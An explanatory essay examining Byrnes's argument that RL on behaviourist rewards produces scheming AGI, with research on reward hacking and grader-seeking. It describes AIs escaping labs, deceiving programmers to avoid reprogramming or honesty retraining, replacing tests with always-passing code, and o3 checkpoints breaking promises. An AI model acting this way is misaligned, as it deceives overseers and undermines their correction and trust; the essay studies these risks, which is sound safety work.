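# Does reinforcement learning on behaviourist rewards produce ruthless AI agents? The argument from brain-like AI

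## What the argument claims and the kind of learning it concerns

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward later. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training chatbots. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the non-profit institute Astera, argues that the method becomes extremely dangerous once it works well enough. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects by itself. He thinks an AGI that learned the way the human brain learns would be ruthless by default, willing to lie, exploit or harm whenever this served its goals, with no intrinsic concern for anyone affected.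 Other researchers, including Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and Rohin Shah, expect more benign results. Nobody has built such a system, so both sides have to reason from weaker algorithms and from people.

The words "by default" refer to a condition on the reward function, the rule that turns events into a number. The claim in Byrnes (2025), *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, covers reward functions that depend only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world, never on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes calls these behaviourist and counts almost every reward function in the research literature among them. In a comment under the post, he states the claim in its narrowest form, that the AI "would love to escape control", provided it felt sure that nobody would catch it.

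This claim is about what the AI wants, and Byrnes sets aside the separate question of whether it ever gets the opportunity to act. He compares the AI to a small boy who enjoys climbing trees and sincerely says he would like to go to outer space, even though any adult can stop him. Byrnes uses "scheming" to mean acting cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm, so an agent that never finds such a chance still counts as a schemer.

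Byrnes's standard example is an AI in a laboratory that would, if it could get away with it, send a copy of itself onto the internet. The copy would gather money, computing power and influence by any available means and use them to help the original achieve its goal. Byrnes doesn't specify the goal, which might be to win video games, to write a good scientific paper, or only to impress the people who grade the paper. He expects that the AI would also want to kill the people in the laboratory, but he doesn't argue for that in the post because a wish to launch coups on the other side of the world is bad enough to prove his point.

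This definition makes the claim hard to test. A schemer with no opportunity to misbehave acts like a cooperative agent, and both would answer "no" if asked whether they would steal money given the chance. So a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence against scheming, and watching a well-behaved system cannot by itself confirm the claim either. Useful evidence has to come from how training works, from agents that wrongly believe they are unobserved, or from inspecting agents' internals.

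### Five premises

Byrnes's short version of the argument is that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that score well, and a powerful accomplice outside the laboratory would help with nearly any score. The accomplice could buy computing time for an agent trained to win games, or hire ghostwriters for an agent trained to write papers. Byrnes says this argument is not airtight, because learning algorithms seldom find the best possible strategy, especially in a setting as complicated as the real world. Even if a strategy would raise the score, training may not produce an agent inclined to use it. The full argument needs five premises to supply that step.

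1. Reward shapes desire. An agent comes to want the kinds of thing that have brought it reward. If the reward depends only on outward behaviour and its effects, then the agent's wants will concern those too, and its intentions can be anything that produces them.
2. Behaviourist rewards cannot separate "do no wrong" from "do not get caught". A penalty for lying arrives only when the overseer notices the lie, so the agent receives the same signals whichever of the two rules the designer had in mind.
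3. The agent learns "do not get caught". No overseer notices everything, so some violations earn reward. "Do not get caught" fits the whole history of rewards, and "do no wrong" fits only most of it.
4. This motive grows into a wish for power. An agent that likes small undetected violations will also like the idea of large ones, and an undetected copy with resources of its own would serve almost any goal.
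5. Only goal pursuit of this kind reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The AI must choose actions for the sake of how the world ends up, which is what philosophers and AI researchers call a consequentialist preference. Imitation of people will not get there.

Byrnes outlines the first four premises in four steps at the end of *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* (2025), though he divides them slightly differently. The fifth premise comes from *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

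The argument for scheming needs all of premises 1 to 4, so refuting any one of them is enough to answer it, at least for this route to scheming. Small doubts about each premise also add up. Someone who gives each of the four a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at about 66 percent for the conclusion. Reaching 90 percent takes about 97 percent confidence in each premise. Byrnes needs confidence of that higher sort, because he writes that behaviourist reward functions are "all doomed" to lead to scheming eventually. His *Self-dialogue* limits this conclusion to the case where these reward functions lead to powerful AGI at all.

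Even if the chain holds, developers could avoid the dangerous kind of AI if AI that imitates people could give them everything they want. Premise 5 is that it can't, which makes the argument a forecast about where AI is heading rather than only a warning about one method.

### How an agent learns from reward

The premises use words such as "want" and "learn" in a sense that comes from the mathematics, so the mathematics is worth a page.

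At each moment the agent is in some state *s*. It takes an action, receives a reward *r*, and moves to a new state *s′*. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The designer writes the reward function, and the agent's learning algorithm then adjusts the policy.

An agent that cared only about the next reward would never study for an exam, so to speak. Training therefore aims at the discounted return, a sum over the rewards to come:

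G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return, and the same reward on the fiftieth step adds less than 0.06. With γ = 0.99, that later reward still adds about 6.1. The designer's choice of γ therefore strongly affects how much training favours patience.

The agent cannot know its return in advance, but it can estimate it. The value function V(*s*), also called the critic, is the agent's learned estimate of how much return will follow from a state. Most algorithms of this family improve the estimate by a rule called the temporal-difference update. After each step the algorithm computes an error,

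δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and then moves the old estimate a small way towards the new information: V(*s*) becomes V(*s*) + αδ, where α is a small learning rate. The error compares what the agent expected with what it got plus what it now expects.

For example, an agent might write software for a human grader. It has finished a draft, and its critic gives that state a value of 5. It submits the draft, receives a reward of 2, and moves on to a new task whose value is 6. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α = 0.1, the error is 2 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 2.4, and the value of having a finished draft rises from 5 to 5.24.

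If the draft had a fault that the agent covered up and the grader missed, the reward would still be 2, so the error would be 2.4 and the value would rise to 5.24. If the grader had spotted the cover-up and given −4, the error would have been −3.6 and the value would have fallen to 4.64. The formula has no term for whether the agent deserved its reward. This part of premise 2 is arithmetic, and the dispute is only about what a clever agent learns from many such updates.

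Over many repetitions, the update raises the value of the states just before a reward, then of the states that lead to those, and so on. In actor-critic learning, the same error also trains the policy (the actor). Actions that turn out better than the critic predicted become more likely, and those that turn out worse become less likely.

The last ingredient is a model of the world. A model-based agent learns to predict which state will follow each action, and this lets it plan. It can imagine several courses of action, check how highly its critic rates the predicted results, and carry out the best. The reward function cannot guide this choice, because the agent has not yet received any reward for plans it has only imagined. Byrnes stresses in *Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard* (2025) that the agent instead consults its critic, the learned value function, during planning. Here, an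 agent "wants" something if its critic rates plans leading to it highly, whether or not the agent has feelings.

Because the reward function and the critic are separate, things can go wrong in two ways. In specification gaming, or reward hacking, the reward function rewards behaviour that the designer did not intend. In a well-known case, a program called PlayFun paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. In goal misgeneralisation, the critic matches the reward function in familiar situations but departs from it in new ones. An agent that keeps learning will usually correct such an error right after acting on it, because the true reward updates the critic. But Byrnes points to plans that updating the critic afterwards would not undo, such as releasing a copy of the agent or rewriting the reward function.

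### What "brain-like" means

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean AI that does the impressive things people do by the same algorithmic methods as the brain. He classes it as a version of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In people, innate drives such as hunger and pain serve as the reward function. The term does not imply artificial neurons that fire like real ones, or a scanned copy of somebody's brain. More importantly, it does not imply human drives, because the programmers would choose the reward function.

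He thinks the existing system most similar to brain-like AGI, for purposes of safety, is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games by building its own model of each game and planning with it. But a brain-like AGI would differ in that it would keep changing its own weights as it worked, with no separate training period, and would keep building on what it had figured out. An agent that started with good intentions could therefore become a somewhat different agent within days.

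Byrnes acknowledges that today's reinforcement learning does very well at chess and Pac-Man but fails in many other settings. He has in mind an algorithm that can handle an open-ended world with rare rewards and make a long plan succeed on the first attempt, as the people behind the Moon landing did. His evidence comes from existing algorithms, which exploit loopholes in their rewards but are weak, and from human brains, which have the required power. Most people are not ruthless, however, which Byrnes attributes to rewards in the brain that are not behaviourist. The argument concerns a system with the power of a human brain and the behaviourist rewards of existing algorithms, and there is no example of that combination to study.

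*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) puts superintelligent brain-like AGI between 5 and 25 years away, though it could also arrive sooner or later.

### How language models learn

Most people have encountered capable AI through large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers train these models in stages and use reinforcement learning only after the first stage.

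In pretraining, a neural network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The network gives every possible token a probability, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the text. To produce text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's prediction of what a person would write thus becomes what it writes. This is imitative learning, and Byrnes stresses how strange it is. When a person listens to someone speak, the brain learns to predict sounds, but speaking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat, and those predictions can't be translated directly into commands. People copy other people when they want to, whereas a pretrained model copies them without any reward having taught it to.

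Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People judge samples of the model's output, developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model, so that an output *y* earns

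R(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where R is the reward model's score, π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to the output, π₀(y) is the probability that it had before, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is about 0.23. Averaged over outputs, the logarithm is what specialists call the KL divergence. Without some such restraint the language model finds text that the reward model wildly overrates. Byrnes's example is the word "bean", over and over. RLHF is behaviourist in his sense, since the reward model sees the text and nothing of the computation behind it.

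Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code many times, and it earns reward when the answer matches the reference answer or the code passes its tests. The check is easy to run and hard to influence with flattery, but it rewards any output that passes. In one DeepMind setup that Byrnes cites, a model could earn reward by replacing the tests with code that always reports success.

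Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 2* that 99 percent of a model's ability comes from imitation in pretraining, and he supports this with an example that he describes as partly made up. A model might produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after RLHF, and 30 percent after RLVR. Measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability, pretraining contributes about 156, RLHF about 3 and RLVR about 5. On the figures he chose, pretraining's share is therefore 95 percent, which is still very large. But measuring in bits favours his conclusion, because most of the bits come from raising the probability from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1 percent, while the step from 1 percent to 30 percent matters most to anyone who needs the proof.

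His other grounds are that RLHF uses far less computing power than pretraining, and that RLVR uses much of its computing power to produce attempts and relatively little to change the weights. But he accepts that the rule of thumb may stop being true if companies scale RLVR up far enough, and a reader of the February 2026 post objected that they were already doing so.

How far the argument applies depends on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes applies it first to brain-like AGI, where reward would build all of the agent's behaviour from scratch. He thinks it would apply equally to future language models if their competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. He does not apply it in full to the models of 2025, which he regarded as generally not scheming, though he saw reports of lying and cheating after reinforcement learning with verifiable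 rewards (RLVR) as a step in the wrong direction.

### How the argument developed

The worry predates the current chatbots. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes says that his main threat model has stayed the same since 2019. He set it out in the fifteen-post series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which began in 2022. In it, he argues that the brain runs a kind of model-based reinforcement learning, that a brain-like AGI would have a slot in its source code for a reward function, and that nobody knows what reward function would keep the AGI from being indifferent to human welfare.

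That left open whether the usual sort of reward would lead to scheming. Byrnes reports that he had strong intuitions in both directions, and in February 2025 he wrote the *Self-dialogue* between an optimist and a pessimist to find out. The pessimist first argues that the AGI would want reward for its own sake and would seize the button that delivers it. The optimist gradually weakens this argument, and the pessimist ends with a different one, about not getting caught, which neither of them had at the start. Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 2* in June, mainly to explain why good behaviour in language models does not reassure him about brain-like AGI. The “Behaviorist” post followed in July. It is a fifth as long as the dialogue and is organised around eight objections.

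He kept revising it. After Rohin Shah objected in the comments, he took the emphasis off a passage about a smooth slope from an untrained network to full scheming, and added that the passage does not settle the question. In December he added a comparison to a prisoner to strengthen his reply on deliberate traps for AI. The revised *Intro* series of January 2026 adds a discussion of why language models have not solved the problem for reinforcement-learning agents, and now treats the design of reward functions as a separate research programme. A month later, his post on ruthless sociopath ASI widened the question from scheming to ruthlessness. He argues there that AI can achieve impressive things in only two ways that work in practice, by pursuing outcomes or by imitating people, and that only the first leads to superintelligence.

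Much of what Byrnes has published since then concerns that last claim. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* appeared in March 2026 and *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* on 24 July. Three days later, *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* restated the whole argument and applied it to any AGI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or by search and planning. Byrnes writes that such algorithms, if they work at all, "would tend to create" ruthless AGIs, a milder phrase than "all doomed". He excludes today's language models from the post's scope because they do not primarily choose their actions in that way. He has also been working on a remedy, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) takes humans' innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for an AGI's reward function. He still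 describes the code that would produce good motives as an unsolved problem.

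## How reward shapes what a brain-like agent wants

Byrnes's first premise is that an agent comes to want the kinds of things that have brought it reward. He bases this on a theory of where people's wants come from, and neuroscience supports some parts of that theory better than others. A similar but separate claim is that a clever agent will want reward itself. Alex Turner has argued against that claim, and recent work on language models has begun to test it.

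### From innate drives to plans

In Byrnes's theory, evolution specified one part of the brain in detail and left much of the rest to learn from experience. The specified part, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two old structures deep in the brain. It supplies the innate drives that serve as the reward function. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world.

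Byrnes describes how these parts produce a decision in *The technical alignment problem* (revised in 2026), the tenth post of his *Intro* series. With a bowl of soup as the example, it goes like this:

1. A Thought Generator, which draws on the learned model of the world, produces a thought. The thought may be a plan, such as walking to the kitchen for some soup.
2. Several Thought Assessors guess which signals from the Steering Subsystem the thought will lead to. The most important of them is the critic, which guesses how good or bad the result will be.
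3. If the guess is good, the thought stays in mind and the person acts on it. If the guess is bad, the brain drops the thought and generates another.
4. The soup turns out to be delicious, or it burns the person's tongue. The Steering Subsystem overrides the critic's guess with a verdict of its own, and the critic learns from the difference.

Byrnes illustrates the third step with an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop. The AGI first considers letting her reprogram it. The critic scores this thought badly because a reprogrammed AGI would stop working on cancer, so the AGI drops it. Next it considers tricking her into leaving it alone. The critic scores this well, so the AGI keeps the thought and starts to work out the details. The AGI may know exactly what the programmer intended, but that knowledge affects its choice only if the critic has learned to factor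 it into its scores.

What the critic learns in the fourth step depends on what the agent believes caused the reward. In another of Byrnes's examples, Tessa punches him in the stomach, and afterwards he feels uneasy when he sees her. If he had mistaken her for her identical twin Jessa, he would feel uneasy around Jessa instead. Byrnes sees human superstitions as errors of this kind. The critic can give credit only to concepts the agent already has. Early in training, an agent may have no concept that matches what the reward function measures, so some other concept gets the credit.

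### What neuroscience supports

The learning rule has the best evidence. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys, which are midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice it did not expect. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead of at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that the temporal-difference error δ behaves the same way. It is positive when things go better than the critic predicted, zero when a reward was fully predicted, and negative when things go worse than predicted.

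In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested in rats whether dopamine causes the learning, which recordings cannot show. They used an effect called blocking. A rat that already knows that one cue predicts sugar learns little about a new cue presented with it, because the sugar is expected. Steinberg's team artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons when the expected sugar arrived. This acted as an error signal, and the rats learned about the new cue as they would have if the sugar had been a surprise.

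Kent Berridge has long argued for a rival theory, in which dopamine mainly makes things attractive in the moment rather than driving learning. Rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food, yet their faces still show pleasure when a researcher puts sugar in their mouths. In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats' bodies of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, although salt had never yet tasted good to them. A critic that only summarised past rewards could not have changed its rating of the lever without a new reward. Byrnes's model can accommodate this result, because its other Thought Assessors could predict the salt itself and the Steering Subsystem could then determine how desirable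 salt is at the moment. But a model with several assessors and a flexible Steering Subsystem could accommodate many results, so any one of them gives it less support.

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed another alternative in 2022, after experiments on mice. In their theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and the brain works backwards from a reward to its probable cause. Other neuroscientists dispute whether the data rule out a temporal-difference account.

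Byrnes's premise could hold even if either rival theory is correct, because it requires only that reward trains some sort of evaluation and that this evaluation selects plans. In Jeong's theory, an animal still learns which things lead to reward. In Berridge's, wants change with the state of the body but still come from innate drives. The claim that the cortex contains almost no knowledge at birth is more open to challenge, since many neuroscientists think it starts with more structure.

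People may not always choose by scoring plans. In the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine writes that people do predict outcomes and choose among them, particularly in important decisions, but otherwise rely more on habit. He thinks that even when they do predict outcomes, they estimate future reward crudely, by imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging them. A brain-like agent might therefore pursue its wants less consistently than the four steps suggest.

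If the theory turned out to be badly wrong about people, somebody could still build an AI that worked as it describes, but Byrnes would lose his evidence that this kind of algorithm can reach human ability.

### Wrong reward, wrong critic

Programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the Steering Subsystem themselves, and the critic would learn from it. Their intentions could therefore be lost at two steps, when they turn their ideas into code and when the critic learns from that code. Specification gaming is a failure at the first step, and goal misgeneralisation is a failure at the second. Machine learning already has a classic example of each.

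In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles and hit them again and again, while the boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

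*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a proxy reward can be hacked. A designer has a true reward function in mind and trains the agent on a proxy for it. The proxy is unhackable if increasing the expected proxy return can never decrease the expected true return. The game score was hackable, because the agent raised it by giving up the race.

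Researchers deal with such failures by switching the agent off, changing the reward function or the environment, and training again. For the boat, they could add waypoints along the course. Byrnes thinks this routine explains why reinforcement learning produces so many impressive results even though its reward functions are so easy to exploit. He expects it to stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat the programmers' corrections as one more obstacle, as in his cancer example. He also warns that an AGI may need a reward for curiosity in order to learn at all, although its designers want curiosity only as a means. An AGI that was curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. He thinks programmers could probably solve this particular problem by turning the curiosity reward off once the AGI is intelligent enough.

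Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues published the classic case of goal misgeneralisation in 2022. They trained an agent on a platform game in which it earned reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward function had no loophole, because it rewarded only reaching the coin. But "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right, which its designers did not intend.

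The two failures can look alike from the outside, but they need different remedies. A better reward function would have fixed the boat's behaviour, while the coin agent already had the right reward function and needed more varied levels or a chance to keep learning.

### Why continual learning changes the picture

The researchers had stopped training the coin agent before they tested it, so it could run past the coin any number of times without learning anything. A brain-like AGI would never stop learning. The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes choosing actions from the process by which feedback changes how an agent chooses them. An agent whose training ends before deployment only chooses actions once deployed, whereas in people both processes run at the same time.

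In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes thinks that how the critic generalises to new situations matters in only two cases, because the reward function corrects the critic as soon as the AGI acts on a mistaken plan.

One is the irreversible action, such as editing the reward function, where the correction comes too late. The other is what Byrnes calls deliberate incomplete exploration. His example is a person who avoids an addictive drug. Her innate reward function would give the drug a very high reward, but her critic has learned to assign high value to her health and her family, so it assigns a low value to the plan of taking the drug. Judged by the reward function, that low value is an error, and taking the drug would correct it. She refuses because she foresees that correction and doesn't want it.

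An AGI with the same foresight could avoid anything it expected to change its wants. It might avoid a button that delivers unlimited reward, and its designers would be glad of that. But it might equally avoid retraining meant to make it more honest.

Byrnes's conclusion is right, but with large exceptions. A capable agent could do many irreversible things without changing its own source code, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or injuring somebody. Correction is also slower than he implies, at least in the simple algorithm. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes only a tenth of the critic's remaining error, so the agent would need about 22 repetitions to remove nine tenths of it. People sometimes learn from a single experience, and a brain-like AGI might too. The argument also depends on the reward function continuing to run after deployment and promptly giving the right reward.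 When the reward is wrong, continual learning trains the critic to make the same error.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. Many researchers at the time assumed that a sufficiently intelligent agent would value the reward signal for its own sake and seize control of whatever produced it, which is called wireheading.

Turner starts from the idea that, after a reward, the learning algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The presses cannot strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot doesn't have any yet. By the time it understands the button, it already cares about rubbish.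 It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish, so it leaves the button alone.

Theorems showing that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest possible return seem to contradict this. Turner replies that these theorems describe an agent that explores all its options, and an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself. He is also not persuaded by the argument that training selects for high reward. If reward comes exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, training selects just as strongly for wanting rubbish in bins as for wanting reward.

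He wrote this about methods such as PPO, a popular algorithm that adjusts a policy directly and doesn't plan with a model of the world. He expected similar conclusions for some planning agents but was less sure of them. It matters here which of his steps still hold for a planner with a critic.

His account of the mechanism is correct. A planner's critic may have learned to respond to rubbish, to the button or to something else, and the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't determine which.

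The step about timing holds only under certain conditions, and blocking shows why. Suppose the robot's critic adds up two weights, one for "rubbish is in the bin" and one for "the trainer is pressing the button". The robot learned about rubbish first, so the weights are 1 and 0. As long as every piece of rubbish brings a reward of 1, the critic predicts the reward correctly and the error is zero. The weight on the button therefore stays at 0 however well the robot understands buttons, which so far supports Turner.

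Suppose the trainer begins to miss some of the robot's work. Whenever rubbish goes into the bin and no press follows, the error is −1 and the weight on rubbish falls. When a press follows, the critic has predicted too little reward, and both weights rise. After enough trials of both kinds, the weight on rubbish approaches 0 and the weight on the button approaches 1, because only the button predicts the reward every time. A critic that keeps learning can therefore drift towards valuing the reward process whenever rewards don't match the task, provided the agent has a concept of that process. Byrnes makes the general point in *The technical alignment problem* that liking reward signals as such is always consistent with an agent's whole history of rewards.

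In Turner's last step, the robot leaves the button alone to protect its existing values, which only an agent that plans ahead can do. The reasoning is the same as in Byrnes's drug example, but it requires a critic that is wrong about reward. Byrnes calls this a catch-22. If the critic predicts reward perfectly, a plan to hack the reward function and set reward to infinity will look excellent, and the agent will carry it out. If the critic doesn't predict reward perfectly, the agent has misgeneralised by definition. Turner's robot leaves the button alone because it has misgeneralised, though in a way its designers would welcome.

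Some of the replies in *When is reward ever the optimization target* go further and deny that the objection holds even for the simple algorithms that Turner had in mind. One respondent considers a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after researchers move the reward to the right one. If researchers instead train a recurrent network, which has a memory, through many such swaps and give it its recent rewards as an input, it will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switch, even though its weights no longer change. So a training algorithm that does no planning has produced a network that tracks reward and adapts to it, which undermines any general rule that such algorithms cannot produce reward optimisers. But the network in the example has only learned to find the rewarded lever,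 and nothing suggests that it would tamper with the reward.

The neuroscientist in the thread thinks people pursue reward badly and more capable minds will do it better. Most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfectly rewarding life. He suggests they picture the grief of the family they would leave behind, and this vivid image outweighs everything else in a rough estimate. Turner would say they refuse because they care about their families, and that reward is only how they came to care. The refusal is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

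Turner himself has given up part of the argument. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur early and reinforcement learning can strengthen them. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing its task.

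### What Byrnes's argument needs

Byrnes can accept most of this, because his argument does not require the agent to want reward. A comment under *Physics of RL* (2026), a post discussed below, compares an agent that wants reward with one that doesn't. Someone who wants to be healthier builds a powerful agent and rewards it based on their own heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The agent might wirehead, setting its own reward to infinity and building a fortress around its processors. Or it might ignore its reward signal and care only about heart rate, sleep and steps. It could then force the person to exercise forever, under threat of death, and prevent anyone from switching it off.

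That second agent learned to care about the things that earned it reward, as Turner says agents do, so his objection doesn't rule it out. His rubbish robot illustrates Byrnes's first premise, since its wants came from its history of rewards. Turner and Byrnes disagree about how dangerous such wants are likely to be. Turner's more hopeful view belongs to shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of learned, context-dependent influences. A later section covers shard theory together with human social drives.

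The comment also distinguishes whether an agent plans ahead from whether it treats the reward process as something it could change, two questions that discussions of reward-seeking tend to merge. Each combination is possible. An agent without foresight could tamper with its reward by accident, get reinforced for it and do it more often. The forced-exercise agent plans far ahead and never touches its reward function. Byrnes's argument requires only an agent of this second kind.

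### When reward-seeking emerges

Whether training makes agents care about the reward process is still worth knowing, because the answer affects which failures developers should look for. *Physics of RL* approaches the question with a toy model. The model sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how the task will be graded and those in which it just does the task. Let *p* be the share of attempts with reasoning about grading, *a* their average reward, and *b* the average reward of the others. The model builds on something like the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

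dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b)

Under this equation, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) grows at the constant rate *a* − *b* while that gap stays the same. If the gap is 0.1, reasoning that initially appears in one attempt in a thousand takes about 69 units of time to reach half of all attempts. Reasoning that starts a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, takes about 138, only twice as long.

But the gap *a* − *b* shrinks as the language model gets better at the tasks themselves. Once its ordinary attempts earn as much as those that consider the grader, the gap is zero and selection stops. Reward-seeking therefore has to become common before then, and the variety of tasks affects whether it does. Reasoning about the grader may transfer from one kind of task to another, whereas a trick for one kind of task often doesn't. With enough kinds of task, reward-seeking can become common even from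 a very low starting probability. In the simulations, the number of kinds needed rises as the starting probability falls, and the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on log-log axes.

This result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The author also assumes that better ordinary skill does not help the attempts that consider the grader, but admits that this is probably unrealistic and proposes experiments to test the model. The hypothesis may not carry over to a brain-like AGI, because the equations describe selection among whole attempts, while a critic gives credit to particular concepts. If it does carry over, a brain-like AGI acting freely in the world may be likely to seek reward, since it would meet an enormous variety of tasks.

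*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI-risk non-profit Redwood Research, argues that reward is only one of several things such an agent might pursue. An agent might want high reward for the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. It might care only about the return that follows its current action. Or it might want influence over the AI that the company finally deploys, even if that means less reward now. Each of these goals would lead to behaviour that training favours, and each is simple enough to apply everywhere. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, and in that case the first two goals produce identical behaviour.

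These differences matter for safety because an agent that cares only about its current action has little opportunity to organise a takeover, while one that cares about a very long episode has more. Redwood also describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training process in a sealed environment. An AI that wants reward now should accept and reveal itself, if it believes the developers. An AI that wants influence after deployment has a reason to decline. Developers who repeatedly train away whatever they can detect may therefore end up with an AI that wants influence after deployment and hides it.

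Redwood gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, that it should earn reward only while this serves its long-term goal. That reasoning may disappear if it never changes what the AI does in training. This is a fair reason to doubt that systems trained on short tasks will scheme. It is weaker for a brain-like AGI, which would presumably use its long-term goals in everyday planning.

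### An experiment on beliefs about the grader

Reward-seeking is difficult to measure directly, because a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gets round this by changing what a model believes. The team trains two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both sets describe only the preferences and never show an AI acting on them.

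Both copies then write code, and the researchers compute

gap = R(grader wants *f*, users want not-*f*) − R(grader wants not-*f*, users want *f*),

where *f* is a style, such as double quotation marks, and R is the share of programs that use it. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The team needed the conflict between the two parties because an earlier version, with documents about only one of them, had failed. Models that learned what one party preferred tended to conclude that the others preferred it too.

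To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the users by 81 percentage points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had not fully learned to please users.

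They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew during training. Preferences among users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

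In a test of honesty, the model must promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. When it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Compared with the second belief, the first roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training.

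This does not refute Turner. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else. The o3 checkpoints had also been trained on text about graders and reward during pretraining, which is what made Turner revise his view, whereas a brain-like agent would have to form those concepts from its own experience. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader rewards.

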